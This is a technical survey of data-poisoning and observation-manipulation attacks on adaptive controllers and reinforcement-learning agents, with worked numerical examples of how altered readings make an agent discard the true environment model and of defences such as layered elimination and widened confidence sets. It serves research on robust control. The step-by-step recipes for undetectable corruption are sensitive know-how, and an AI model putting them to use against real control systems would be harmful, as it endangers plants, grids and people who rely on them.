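# Manipulating observations to steer which environment model an agent chooses

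## What does it mean to steer an agent's choice of model?

An adaptive agent is a controller or learning program that learns from its observations how its surroundings respond to its actions. Engineers want such agents for robots, vehicles and power plants, where exact equations are hard to obtain. The agent has a set of candidate environment models, called its model class. Each model is a rule that predicts the next observation from the present state and the agent's action. In model selection, the agent uses its evidence to choose, weight or fit a model from the class, and then acts on the result.

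Anyone who can influence the evidence can therefore influence which model the agent chooses, and so everything it does afterwards, without changing its program or objective. Below, "attacker" means anyone who alters observations, records or physical disturbances to mislead the agent.

Ho, Le and colleagues (2021), in *Online Robust Control of Nonlinear Systems with Large Uncertainty*, describe the agent's cycle as a short algorithm. At each time step, the agent adds the latest state and action to its history and passes the history to a selection procedure, which returns one model. A separate design procedure returns a policy (a rule from states to actions) suited to that model. The agent takes the action the policy gives, and the real system's state changes according to its true dynamics. The design procedure receives only the selected model, so it can work perfectly and still produce the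 wrong action. Ho and colleagues prove that their agent makes only finitely many mistakes even under the worst disturbances, provided the true system belongs to the model class. However, the algorithm treats the recorded states as accurate, and the proof does not cover false ones.

### A system with one unknown number

The smallest useful example has a single unknown:

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t) + w(t)

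The state x(t) is how far some quantity, such as a temperature, is from its target at time t. The input u(t) is the agent's action. The disturbance w(t) is an unmeasured push on the state, which may be random or chosen by the attacker. The constant parameter a determines what happens if the agent does nothing. With a = 0.5 the deviation halves at each step, and with a = 2 it doubles. The agent knows that w(t) never exceeds 1 in size and that a lies between −Δ and Δ. Each value of a in that interval is one environment model, and the interval is the model class.

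If the agent knew a, it would play u(t) = −a·x(t), leaving only the disturbance. With an estimate â in place of a, the next state is (a − â)·x(t) + w(t), so the model error multiplies the state. An error smaller than 1 does limited harm, but a larger one, if it persists, makes the deviation grow without bound. *Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal* (Ho, 2026) studies exactly this system and notes that once Δ reaches 1, no fixed rule of the form u = −k·x keeps the state bounded for every possible a, so the agent has to learn.

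Suppose that a is 1.2, the state is 4, the agent plays −2 and the disturbance is 0.2. The next state is then 4.8 − 2 + 0.2 = 3. The agent sees the 4, the −2 and the 3, and has to draw a conclusion about a.

### Four ways to select a model

An agent that trusts its limit on the disturbance can discard every model that would need a disturbance larger than 1 to explain the data. The remaining models form the consistent set, which *Active exploration in adaptive model predictive control* (2020) defines as all parameters that could have generated the measurements. In the example, 4a must lie within 1 of 5, so a lies between 1 and 1.5. In general, each transition restricts a to an interval of width 2/|x(t)|, and the agent keeps only the values that lie in every interval so far. The controller that Ho analyses then uses the midpoint of the remaining values to choose its action.

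Fitting by least squares discards nothing. The agent picks the value of a that makes the sum of squared residuals smallest, a residual being the gap between what a model predicted and what the agent observed. For the scalar system the answer is

â = Σ x(t)·[x(t+1) − u(t)] / Σ x(t)²

which gives 5/4 = 1.25 from the single transition above. Putting the true equation into the formula shows the error: â − a = Σ x(t)·w(t) / Σ x(t)². The numerator grows when disturbances line up with the state, and the denominator grows when the state moves far from zero. Least squares is a standard tool of system identification, the estimation of a system's equations from recorded inputs and outputs. According to Russo (2023), in *Analysis and Detectability of Offline Data Poisoning Attacks on Linear Dynamical Systems*, most control methods that work directly from data rely on it.

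A Bayesian agent gives each model a starting probability, multiplies it by the probability that model assigned to the observation, and rescales the results to sum to 1. If the disturbance is Gaussian with standard deviation 0.5, the example transition shifts the odds between a = 1.2 and a = 1.5 towards 1.2 by a factor of about 7, because their residuals are 0.2 and −1. The value 1.5 loses weight but stays possible, and elimination would also have kept it, at the edge of its window.

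When the form of the equations is unknown, the agent can train a neural network on recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. The network is a world model if the agent uses it to plan or to train a policy. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (Hu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) describes a version in which training minimises the summed squared distance between predicted and recorded next states. This is least squares again, but with a much larger model class and no formula for the solution. The agent then runs candidate action sequences through the network and takes the first action of the best one. A small error in one prediction can compound over the rest of the predicted sequence.

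### Ruling out the truth and keeping a falsehood alive

An attacker may want the agent to discard the true model or to keep treating a false model as possible. These two goals require different methods.

To rule out the true model, the attacker must supply evidence that the true model could not have produced. In the example where the real state was 3, suppose the agent reads 3.9 instead. Elimination then places a between 1.225 and 1.725, which excludes the true value, 1.2. With a = 1.2, a next state of 3.9 would have needed a disturbance of 1.1, and the agent allows at most 1. More generally, Russo proves that for linear systems, the true model remains consistent with altered data exactly when all the disturbances it would need to explain those data lie in the allowed set.

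An attacker who can only push the real system within the assumed limit therefore can never make an eliminating agent with accurate sensors discard the true model, because that model and the disturbance that actually occurred always explain the readings. To get the true model discarded, the attacker needs a false reading, a false record or a push beyond the limit. Once the agent discards the true model, 1.2, no later accurate observation can bring it back, because the consistent set only shrinks.

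An agent that fits or weights its models rules them out only by degree. Russo observes that if the agent admits disturbances of any size, the true model stays compatible with whatever data the attacker writes, though it may need a very improbable run of disturbances to explain them. The attacker then aims to move the estimate away from the true value or to lower the probability the agent assigns to the true model.

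An attacker can keep an agent from ruling out a false model without supplying false evidence, simply by preventing informative evidence from arriving. For example, the window of width 2/|x(t)| is half a unit wide at a state of 4 and 4 units wide at a state of 0.5, and at a state of exactly 0 the transition gives no information about a. Data can distinguish between models only when there is excitation, meaning variation in the states and inputs that makes different models predict different things. *Robust adaptive model predictive control with persistent excitation conditions* (2022) shows that, with suitable disturbances and data that stay exciting over time, the set of parameters not yet ruled out shrinks to the true value with probability 1. This guarantee no longer holds if an attacker removes the excitation.

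In the scalar system, an attacker can do this even when the sensors report the state correctly. Suppose the state is 0 and the agent applies a test input of 0.7. The attacker responds with a disturbance of −0.7, so the state stays at 0 and no value of a is ruled out. A check for impossible observations finds nothing, because every observation was possible under every model. As Ho points out, an attacker who keeps the state small forever teaches the controller nothing but also causes no large deviation. The damage occurs when the state does move and the agent acts on a model that it should have been able to discard.

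### The attacker's four choices

A threat model describes what an attacker can do, and results about attacks and defences mean little without one. For attacks on model selection, it specifies what the attacker alters, when, with what knowledge and within what budget. The table lists the possible targets for the running example.

| What the attacker alters | In the scalar system | Effect on the real state |
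|---|---|---|
| Sensor readings | The agent reads x(t) plus an error of the attacker's choosing | Indirect, through the agent's mistaken input |
| Stored records | The history contains false entries | None until the agent next fits a model to it |
| Physical disturbances | The attacker chooses w(t) | Immediate, and an honest sensor shows it |
| The attacker's own behaviour | The attacker is part of what the agent models, and acts so as to suggest a wrong rule | Immediate, and an honest sensor shows it |

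Attackers can combine these methods. Teixeira, Shames and colleagues (2012), in *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries*, cite an irrigation system that lost water through a pump while corrupted level readings hid the loss. A false reading affects two transitions, the one that ends with it and the one that starts from it, so a careful attacker has to plan for both. For example, the reading of 3.9 in place of 3 also shifts the disturbance the true model needs at the next step by −1.2 × 0.9 = −1.08.

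NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on machine learning by whether they occur during training or after deployment. Data poisoning, which alters the records a model learns from, belongs to training. The distinction is less clear for an adaptive agent, because it keeps learning while in use. An attacker who corrupts a finished data set can study all of it before choosing what to change. But when an agent learns as it acts, the attacker must commit to each alteration before the later data exist, as Sun, Huo and Huang (2020) stress in *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics*.

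An attacker's knowledge has several parts. NIST distinguishes white-box attackers, who know the learning system fully, from black-box attackers, who know little or nothing about its insides, with grey-box attackers in between. Sun and colleagues separate knowledge of the agent from knowledge of the environment, and call an attacker who has both omniscient. In the running example, an attacker who does not know a cannot work out the smallest lie that would eliminate it. Teixeira and colleagues also separate prior knowledge of the system from the ability to read its live data. A replay attack, which plays old sensor readings back to the controller, needs live access but no model of the system. Many published attacks assume white-box knowledge in order to establish what the worst attacker could do. This is a fair way to test a defence, but it is poor evidence of how often such attacks would succeed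 in practice.

The corruption budget limits how many observations the attacker alters, or the total size of the alterations. Sun and colleagues cap the number of training rounds the attacker may alter and the size of the change in each round. Hu and colleagues cap the fraction of recorded transitions the attacker may alter. Ho lets the attacker act at every step but limits each push to at most 1. These budgets are hard to compare because the same alteration does very different damage to different agents. Altering one next-state record by 0.9 made the eliminating agent permanently discard the true model. The same alteration to one of a thousand records taken at a state of 4 would move the least-squares estimate by about 0.0002, although a large enough alteration to a single record can move that estimate by any amount.

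Russo shows that a small budget, which limits the size of the alterations, is also not enough to make an attack stealthy, meaning able to pass the defender's statistical checks. Tests can detect changes in the pattern of the residuals as well as in their size.

### Momentary deception and altered rewards

Much of the literature on attacks against learning systems is about deceiving a fixed policy, not steering an agent's choice of model. *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes test-time attacks, which change a decision, from poisoning, which changes the policy that makes the decisions. Suppose a controller always plays u = −1.2·x. If it reads 5 when the state is 4, it plays −6 instead of the correct −4.8, and the state lands 1.2 too low. The controller corrects itself at the next accurate reading. But an agent that has settled on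 the wrong value of the model parameter *a* keeps making errors even when every reading is accurate.

Altering only the rewards changes what a learning agent aims for but leaves its predictions about the environment correct. Rakhsha and colleagues studied attacks on both rewards and transition dynamics for agents that plan from a given model. They found that an attacker who can alter rewards freely can always make a chosen policy look best. Doing so by altering the transition dynamics is harder and sometimes impossible. The attacker's problem is simpler with rewards because changing them does not affect how often each policy visits each state, whereas changing the dynamics does.

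An attacker can mislead a power grid's control centre into choosing the wrong model of the grid. The control centre infers from circuit-breaker signals which lines are connected, and uses the resulting map to interpret its meter readings. Jia, Kim and colleagues (2012), in *Impact of Data Quality on Real-Time Locational Marginal Price*, show how an attacker can report a live line as disconnected and adjust a few nearby meter readings so that the data fit the false map and not the true one. The attacker in Deka, Baldick and Vishwanath (2015), *One Breaker is Enough*, cannot change any meter value, but can still mislead the control centre by blocking some readings and falsifying the breaker status of one line.

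## How can false evidence make an agent discard the true model?

A single false record can make an eliminating agent discard the true model, as the reading of 3.9 did above. The attacker has to make the record false enough to rule out the true model, but not so false that it contradicts the honest records and reveals the attack.

With several states and inputs, the scalar system becomes x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·u(t) + w(t), where the matrices A and B are unknown. The agent eliminates pairs (A, B) the same way it eliminated single numbers.

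Suppose that the attacker adds δx(t) to the recorded state and δu(t) to the recorded input. To explain the altered data, the true model then needs the disturbance

w̃(t) = w(t) + δx(t+1) − A·δx(t) − B·δu(t)

By Russo's compatibility lemma, the attacker only needs to push one w̃(t) outside the allowed set to make the agent discard the true model. Because w̃(t) includes the real disturbance w(t), a small change to the observations is enough when w(t) happens to have moved the state in the direction the attacker needs.

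### A loud lie and a quiet one

This example uses the scalar system with a = 0.5, no input and disturbances of at most 1. Each transition is a separate record, so changing the next state in one record doesn't affect the others. Two records both start from a state of 4 with a disturbance of 0, so the true next state in each is 2. The attacker leaves the first record unchanged. For a model to fit that record, 4a must be within 1 of 2, so a must be between 0.25 and 0.75.

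Now the attacker changes the next state in the second record to 6. That record alone limits a to values between 1.25 and 1.75. No value lies in both intervals, so the consistent set is empty. The agent can tell that something is wrong, but not which record is false.

If the attacker writes 3.2 instead, the second record restricts *a* to between 0.55 and 1.05, and the two records together restrict it to between 0.55 and 0.75. This rules out the true value, 0.5, which would have needed a disturbance of 1.2. Nothing looks wrong to the agent, because its consistent set also shrinks when it learns from unaltered data.

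Here, any altered value above 3 removes the true model from the set, and any value up to 4 leaves the set non-empty, so the attacker needs a value above 3 and no higher than 4. Hitting that range reliably requires knowledge of the system. Suppose disturbances are equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, and an attacker who cannot see them adds 1.5 to the second reading. This removes the true model without emptying the set half the time, leaves the true model in the set a quarter of the time, and empties the set a quarter of the time. The attacker could also leave the state unchanged and record an input of −1.2 that the agent never applied. This has the same effect as changing the state to 3.2, because the calculation uses only the next state minus the input.

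The harm in this example is slight, because an agent that uses the midpoint, 0.65, has an error of 0.15 and the state still settles. The harm is more serious for controllers that guarantee safety for every model in the consistent set, because the guarantee does not cover the real system once the true model is outside the set. False records also do more damage early. If the record with the 6 had come first, the agent would have believed that a was about 1.5. At a state of 4 it would have played −6, and the state would have landed near −4 instead of near 0. The next accurate record would then have ruled out every model left in the set.

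Even the quiet lie may eventually be detected. Once the agent believes that a is at least 0.55, an honest record from a state of 4 contradicts that belief whenever the disturbance falls below −0.8. If disturbances are evenly spread, such contradictions occur in one of every ten records from a state of 4 and one of every forty from a state of 1. A smaller lie takes longer to detect but also changes the estimate less.

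Sensor attacks have a similar threshold. *Secure Set-based State Estimation for Safety-Critical Applications under Adversarial Attacks on Sensors* (2023) derives an attack size above which no predicted state can be consistent with the falsified reading, so the estimator can discard the sensor. Below that size, the estimator may miss the attack.

### What a wider noise limit saves, and what it costs

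The obvious protection is to assume a larger limit on the disturbance than the system has. Russo notes that when the disturbances needed to explain the altered data fall outside the allowed set, the user has to enlarge that set to recover the true model. The table shows three assumed limits for the example above. Its last column gives the expected width of the consistent set after 99 unaltered records from a state of 4, when the real disturbances are spread evenly between −1 and 1.

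| Assumed limit | Second record altered to 3.2 | Second record altered to 6 | Width after 99 honest records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 to 0.75, truth lost quietly | Empty, agent alerted | 0.01 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 to 0.8, truth kept | Empty, agent alerted | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.3 to 1, truth kept | Only the value 1, truth lost quietly | 0.51 |

With the correct limit, the set keeps shrinking because a disturbance occasionally comes close to 1 or −1 and rules out nearly everything on one side of the truth. If the limit is set to 2, no real disturbance comes close to 2 or −2, and at this state the set never becomes narrower than 0.5, however long the agent waits. In general, the remaining width is twice the excess in the limit divided by the largest state visited, so unless the state grows, a loose limit stops learning before the agent reaches the true value.

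*Learning the Uncertainty Sets of Linear Control Systems via Set Membership* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) proves that a tight limit on the disturbances can make elimination learn quickly. For common disturbance distributions, such as the uniform one, and with enough excitation, the size of the consistent set shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/T after T records, while the usual error bound for least squares shrinks only as 1/√T. Four times as much data therefore cuts the size of the set to about a quarter, but the least-squares bound only to a half. However, the guarantee for elimination worsens faster as the number of states and inputs grows. When the limit is unknown, Li and colleagues learn a cautious one from the data and keep the 1/T rate, but their analysis assumes that nobody has tampered with the data. An attacker who writes large disturbances into the records could presumably inflate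 a learned limit as well.

The last row of the table shows a second drawback. With a limit of 2, the lie that previously raised the alarm no longer does, because exactly one value now fits both the altered record and the honest one, and that value is wrong. The attacker needs a bigger lie than before, but the range of lies that have an effect without raising the alarm is twice as wide.

The example also shows how a natural way of repairing an empty set can fail. *Set-Membership Localization via Range Measurements* (2026), which estimates positions from distance readings, finds the smallest widening of the noise limits that makes the set non-empty again. Any widening above zero correctly shows that some reading broke the original limits, but the repaired set may still exclude the true value. In the example, the smallest sufficient limit is 2, which leaves the false value of 1, while the true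 value would need a limit of 4.

Another approach keeps the limit tight but allows a few records to be wrong. *Contractor Filters* (Rohou, 2026) uses a q-relaxed intersection, which keeps every point that satisfies all but at most q of the constraints. The paper applies this to a robot's position, allowing at most q bad measurements in any window of fixed length. In simulated localisation tests with outliers, the method kept the true position in every configuration, while a particle filter, which tracks a finite sample of guesses, became less reliable under persistent bias.

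The same operation works on model parameters. Suppose the running example has a third, honest record with a disturbance of −0.4, which restricts the parameter a to between 0.15 and 0.65. Strict intersection of all three records gives 0.55 to 0.65, which excludes the true value. Keeping every value that satisfies at least two of the records gives 0.25 to 0.75, which includes it. In general, if the agent keeps every model that contradicts at most q records, an attacker who alters at most q records cannot remove the true model. But the agent then needs q + 1 honest records that contradict a false model before it drops that model, and the user has to know q.

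### Dropping the best option

Many agents cannot put a hard limit on noise, so they discard a hypothesis when the data make it very unlikely. The clearest results on attacks against this kind of elimination come from bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and observes a random reward from that arm only. The agent selects a hypothesis about which arm has the highest average reward, and the attacker alters the rewards. Regret measures the agent's performance as the total reward lost compared with always playing the best arm.

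In active arm elimination, a standard method, the agent plays the arms in turn and keeps an average reward for each. After n plays of an arm, with high probability, its true mean is within a width of about √(log T / n) of that average, where T is the total number of rounds. When one arm's average exceeds another's by more than the sum of their widths, the agent permanently drops the arm with the lower average. Without an attacker, regret grows only with log T.

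Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, point out that this efficiency also makes the agent vulnerable. The agent permanently discards arms based on a short early phase, so an attacker can make it drop the best arm by corrupting on the order of log T steps out of T.

Suppose T is a million and two arms give average rewards of 0.8 and 0.5. With honest rewards, the agent needs about 610 plays of each arm to drop the worse one, and loses about 180 in total. If the attacker instead sets the better arm's early rewards to 0, then after about 220 plays of each arm the averages are 0 and 0.5, the widths are about 0.25 each, and the agent drops the better arm. The attacker has altered rewards by less than 180 in total, and the agent then loses 0.3 in almost every remaining round, or nearly 300,000 overall.

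An agent that shifts its preferences gradually does not have this particular weakness. *Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits* (2025) analyses a learner that keeps a probability of choosing each arm. A burst of corruption raises the expected probability of choosing a wrong arm, and uncorrupted rewards then lower it. The paper bounds the length of each recovery and shows that overlapping bursts do no more harm than they would separately.

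### The layered cure

Lykouris and colleagues build their defence for elimination in stages, starting with the simplest version, which widens the confidence intervals. If the attacker can alter rewards by at most C in total, the average over n plays can move by at most C/n, so the agent adds C/n to the usual width. The best arm then survives with high probability. In the example, with a C of 200, the width after 220 plays is more than 1, so the attack fails. But the agent has to know C, and the wider intervals slow its learning even when nobody attacks. It would then need about 2,600 plays to drop the worse arm, instead of 610.

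The next version runs two copies of the elimination procedure. The fast copy uses narrow intervals and makes most of the decisions. The slow copy runs in a random fraction 1/C of the rounds, uses only the data from those rounds, and has slightly wider intervals. Whenever the slow copy drops an arm, the fast copy drops it too.

Random sampling protects the slow copy because the attacker must fix each round's altered rewards before the agent draws its choice. The attacker sees the agent's probabilities and the honest rewards, but cannot tell which copy will receive the corruption. If the total corruption is C and the slow copy runs with probability 1/C, that copy receives about 1 unit in expectation, whatever C is. Lykouris and colleagues prove that, with probability 1 − δ, it receives at most ln(1/δ) + 3 units while it is exploring. A small fixed allowance in its intervals is therefore enough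 to cover the corruption.

The full algorithm does not require knowing C. It keeps about log T copies, called layers, each slower and more robust than the one before.

1. The agent draws layer ℓ with probability 2^(−ℓ), and gives any leftover probability to layer 1.
2. It plays whichever remaining arm that layer has played least, and updates that layer's averages only.
3. If one arm's average in the layer now exceeds another's by more than the sum of their widths, the agent drops the worse arm from this layer and from every faster one.
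4. If the drawn layer has no arms left, the agent plays an arm from the fastest layer that still has one.

Suppose the attacker's budget in the two-armed example is 200. Layer 8 runs once in 256 rounds, so it receives less than 1 unit of corruption in expectation. It needs roughly 790 plays of each arm to identify the worse one, which takes about 400,000 rounds. The agent then removes the worse arm from all the faster layers. If one of those layers had already dropped the better arm by mistake, it now has no arms left, so the agent uses a slower layer that still has the better arm. The error would otherwise have been permanent, but it still lasts about 400,000 rounds, which is long given the attacker's small budget.

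The proved regret bound grows in proportion to C, multiplied by the number of arms and logarithmic factors and divided by the gap between the best arm and the others. The algorithm does not need C as an input. Lykouris and colleagues also show that no algorithm can do fundamentally better. An agent with logarithmic regret on uncorrupted data can only rarely try an arm that looks inferior, so there must be a long stretch in which it hardly tries that arm at all. An attacker who corrupts the rounds before that stretch can make the best arm look inferior throughout it, causing regret at least proportional to C.

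These protections depend on the attacker moving before the agent's random draw. An attacker who sees the chosen action first can save the whole budget for the slow layers, which then lose their protection. *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (2026) cites a theorem by He and colleagues for linear bandits, where rewards depend linearly on d features of the action. The theorem covers any algorithm that does not know C and whose regret on honest data is at most R, with R growing more slowly than T. An attacker who sees the actions can force such an algorithm into regret proportional to T with a budget of only about R/d, which is smaller for algorithms that perform better on honest data.

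Recent work on such attackers therefore tends to assume that the agent knows C or an upper limit on it. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) makes this assumption in a harder problem, where the uncorrupted rewards may also change from round to round.

### Enlarged confidence sets in adaptive control

Controllers that estimate a whole system can use a method similar to widening the intervals. *Regret Bounds for LQ Adaptive Control Under Database Attacks* (Abbaszadeh Chekan and Langbort, 2020) studies linear-quadratic control, in which the system is linear and the cost is a weighted sum of squared states and inputs. It starts from an algorithm by Abbasi-Yadkori and Szepesvári, which estimates the system matrices A and B by least squares and draws an ellipsoid around the estimate that contains the true matrices with high probability. The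 algorithm then picks the model in the ellipsoid with the lowest predicted cost and controls the system as if that model were true. Without an attacker, its regret grows as √T.

The attacker in this study alters past states in the database from which the controller learns, but not the live sensor readings. The false records shift the centre of the ellipsoid, and because the original radius allows only for random noise, the true model can end up outside. Abbaszadeh Chekan and Langbort add terms to the radius to cover the largest shift the alterations could cause, given a known limit Λ on the size of each one.

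The true model stays inside the ellipsoid with high probability, but the ellipsoid can widen over time. The added terms grow in proportion to Λ·t, because the proof allows for an attacker who falsifies observations in the same direction at every step. The accumulated data shrink the ellipsoid's width only by a factor proportional to √t, so in the worst case the width grows roughly as Λ·√t, limited only by the prior bounds on A and B. The paper claims linear regret in one place and sublinear regret in another, but its printed bound, with Λ constant, grows faster than T and supports neither.

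The evidence that the method helps comes from a simulation of 8,000 steps, repeated 50 times. The unmodified controller's estimates drifted away from the true values, and its regret appeared to grow linearly. The corrected controller kept its estimates close to the truth and had lower regret. However, the simulated system was scalar, with both parameters equal to 0.001, so its state died away almost at once and the input hardly affected it. The corrected controller also set its radius with a formula that contains the attacker's actual alterations, which a real controller would not know. The simulation therefore gives little evidence of how the method would perform on an unstable system under a hidden attack.

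Later work has changed the problem more than it has improved this bound. *Adversarially Robust Multitask Adaptive Control* (2025) gives regret bounds for groups of linear-quadratic systems that learn together while some of them send corrupted updates. Each system can compare the updates it receives from the others, which a single controller with a poisoned database cannot do.

### Treating the amount of corruption as a model to select

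Multi-armed bandits and linear systems are special cases of a Markov decision process, in which the agent moves between states with probabilities that depend on its actions. In *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021) let the attacker change both the rewards and these transition probabilities. Algorithms already existed for a known amount of corruption. When the amount is unknown, Wei and colleagues treat it as something to select from the evidence, along with the model of the environment.

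The method runs several copies of a robust algorithm, each assuming twice as much corruption as the one before. Copies that assume more corruption run less often, as in the layered bandit algorithm. Over a million rounds, the lowest assumed level is about 1,000. The copy that assumes about 4,000 runs in one round out of eight, so it only has to tolerate about 500.

The agent then compares the copies' total rewards, scaling each one up to allow for how rarely that copy ran. If a copy that assumes little corruption falls behind a more cautious one by more than its own guarantee and random variation allow, the agent concludes that the lower assumption is false. It drops the lowest assumed level of corruption and starts again with the rest.

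An attacker might try to exploit this selection step by pushing the agent toward ever more cautious assumptions. Wei and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the comparison never triggers as long as the real corruption stays below the lowest level still in use. To make the agent discard an assumption about the amount of corruption, the attacker therefore has to corrupt more than that assumption allows.

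When the states and actions are few enough to list, an algorithm can achieve regret that grows as √T + C without knowing C. Two earlier algorithms for unknown C had regret bounds with C² terms. If T is a million and C is 2,000, then ignoring constants, √T + C is 3,000, while C² is four million, more than the agent could possibly lose. For decision processes that are too large to list but linear in known features, Wei and colleagues reach √T + C only with an algorithm that is impractical to compute. Their efficient algorithm has regret of order √((1 + C)·T), or about 45,000 for the same numbers.

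For linear bandits whose available actions change from round to round, Wei and colleagues' bound multiplies C by d⁴, where d is the number of features. In 2023, Hanna and colleagues reduced this factor to d^1.5 for action sets drawn independently each round. With ten features, that lowers it from 10,000 to about 32. *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026) extends the result to action sets that depend on the previous ones.

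*Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (2026) gives a regret bound of a different form, U + √(U·C) plus smaller terms, where U is roughly the regret from learning on uncorrupted data. For large C, this is much smaller than a term proportional to C. It need not contradict the lower bounds, because the dependence on C changes with how regret is defined. Wei and colleagues say that an earlier bound of the same form used a different definition of regret, and they list that bound as linear in C under their own definition.

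An agent's performance can also be compared with what was achievable in the corrupted environment, rather than in the clean one. *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (2026) attributes to Jin and colleagues a bound of √K plus the corruption of the transitions, over K episodes, which uses the corrupted environment as the standard. An agent could do well by that standard and still have learned little about the clean environment.

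### Learned transition models

*Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to this section's question, because its agent selects explicitly from a class of transition models. The agent acts for T episodes of H steps each. At every step, the attacker sees the state and the action and may change the probabilities of the next state.

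The agent scores each model by its log-likelihood, the sum of the log-probabilities the model gave to the observed transitions. It keeps every model whose score is within a fixed margin of the best, permanently discards the others, and acts on the most optimistic model that remains. Without further protection, an attacker could target rarely visited situations, where a few false transitions can decide between two models.

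Ye and colleagues therefore give such transitions less weight. For each new transition, the agent computes how strongly the remaining models disagree about it, relative to how much they disagreed about the earlier data. A high ratio means that this one transition could decide between models that the earlier data barely distinguish. If the ratio exceeds a threshold, the agent divides the transition's contribution to the score by an amount proportional to the ratio. The threshold is lower when the agent expects more corruption. Because the weights become stricter as C grows, the margin that keeps the true model in the confidence set can stay about the same size instead of growing with C.

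The resulting regret is of order √T + C, where T is the number of episodes and C is the amount of corruption. The first term is the regret from learning without an attacker. It grows more slowly than T, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. The second term comes from the attacker. Because it is added to the first instead of multiplying it, each further unit of corruption increases the regret by a roughly fixed amount. Leaving out constants, an agent loses about 1,000 over a million episodes without an attacker, and about 2,000 with a corruption of 1,000. If the attacker corrupts a constant share of all episodes, C grows in proportion to T and the average loss does not shrink to zero. The constants depend on the length of an episode and on how many distinct situations the agent must see before it can tell the models apart.

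No algorithm can remove the second term. Ye and colleagues construct linear decision processes with d features in which every algorithm, even one that knows C, has expected regret of at least (H − 2)(d − 1)C/64. Their upper bound matches this up to constants and logarithmic factors, and still appears to be the best available for transition models learned by maximum likelihood.

The same additive form has since appeared in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026), which studies an attacker who flips human preference labels but leaves the transitions alone. The agent tries to improve the worst fraction α of its outcomes, and this caution makes corruption more harmful. The ordinary learning term grows as 1/√α, while the corruption term grows as 1/α. For an agent concerned with the worst 5% of outcomes, these factors are about 4.5 and 20.

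Ye and colleagues' guarantee rests on two assumptions that do not hold for the eliminating agent at the start of this section. First, the attacker can change how likely a next state is, but cannot produce one that was impossible under the true model. Second, every model in the class must give each transition a probability within some fixed factor B of the true one. A single observation can then change the difference in score between a model and the truth by at most log B, so no single record can eliminate the true model. An agent with a hard noise limit violates the second assumption, because its models give zero probability to anything beyond the limit. The record altered to 3.2 violates the first, because it is impossible under the true model, so the theorem does not cover it.

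The agent also has to know or guess C. If the guess is too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and regret may grow in proportion to T. If it is too high, the guess replaces C in the bound. A guess of about √T adds almost nothing to the bound, because the ordinary learning term is already that large. The sampling method of Wei and colleagues doesn't remove this requirement, because here the attacker sees the action before choosing the corruption.

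For an agent that learns from a finished data set, Ye and colleagues replace optimism with pessimism, so the agent chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across the remaining models. Its shortfall from the best policy is then of order 1/√T + C/T, where T is the number of recorded trajectories and C is the total corruption. Both terms grow when the data cover the possible situations poorly. More data reduces the second term only if the corrupted share falls. If every batch contains 1% of the possible corruption, the second term stays the same.

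These theorems are about an algorithm that nobody could yet run on a large model class, because it must search every model at each update. Ye and colleagues suggest estimating the disagreement between models by training several networks from different random starting points and measuring how much their predictions differ, but they leave the practical version to future work.

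## How can an attacker keep a false model alive?

An attacker who can only apply real pushes within the assumed limit cannot make the agent discard the true model. But the attacker can choose pushes that keep false models in the consistent set, then do damage while the agent acts on one of them. Ho works out exactly how much damage is possible in the scalar system x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t) + w(t).

Ho treats the problem as a game that starts at a state of 0, with a between −Δ and Δ and each push at most 1 in size. The agent tries to minimize the peak, which is the largest distance from 0 that the state ever reaches, and the attacker tries to maximize it. Ho proves that the lowest peak an agent can guarantee is 1 + Δ. The 1 comes from the disturbance, and even an agent that knew a could not avoid it, while the Δ comes from not knowing a.

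### One free push

When Δ = 3, the best guaranteed peak is 4. The state is 0 and the best agent does nothing. The attacker pushes by 1, and the state moves to 1. A transition from 0 gives no information about a, so the consistent set still runs from −3 to 3.

The agent now has to act at a state of 1 without knowing even the sign of a. Its best choice is to do nothing again, which leads to a state of 4 if a is 3 and the attacker pushes by another 1. Any other input allows a state farther from 0 at one of the extreme values of a. For example, an input of 0.5 allows a state of 4.5 if a is 3, and an input of −0.5 allows −4.5 if a is −3.

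The jump to 4 also ends the attack. No push can be larger than 1, so if the state went from 1 to 4 without any input, a must be at least 3. The agent already knew that a is at most 3, so a must equal 3. From then on the agent cancels a·x exactly, and the state stays between −1 and 1.

In this game the attacker effectively picks a as well as the pushes, and can delay choosing a until the agent has acted, because nothing observed so far depends on it. A real attacker cannot choose a, so a peak of 4 is possible only for the worst values. But it can still do harm when a is mild. Suppose a is 0.5, so that an agent that did nothing would never see a state beyond 2. Two pushes of 1 take the state to 1 and then to 1.5. The values of a that fit these readings run from 0.5 to 2.5, so an agent that uses the midpoint acts as if a were 1.5 and plays −2.25. A push of −1 then sends the state to −2.5, even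 though every reading was accurate and every push was within the limit.

### Evidence arrives with exposure

After the first push, the attacker can accept a smaller second state to keep more false models alive. The table shows the options for Δ = 3 against an agent that acts on the midpoint of the consistent set.

| Second state | Values of a still possible | Largest possible third state |
|---|---|---|
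| 4 | 3 only | 1 |
| 3 | 2 to 3 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1 to 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 to 2 | 2 |

Between 2 and 4, each extra unit of deviation reduces the remaining uncertainty by one unit. Deviating less keeps false models alive, but the third state then never reaches 4, which the attacker could have reached immediately.

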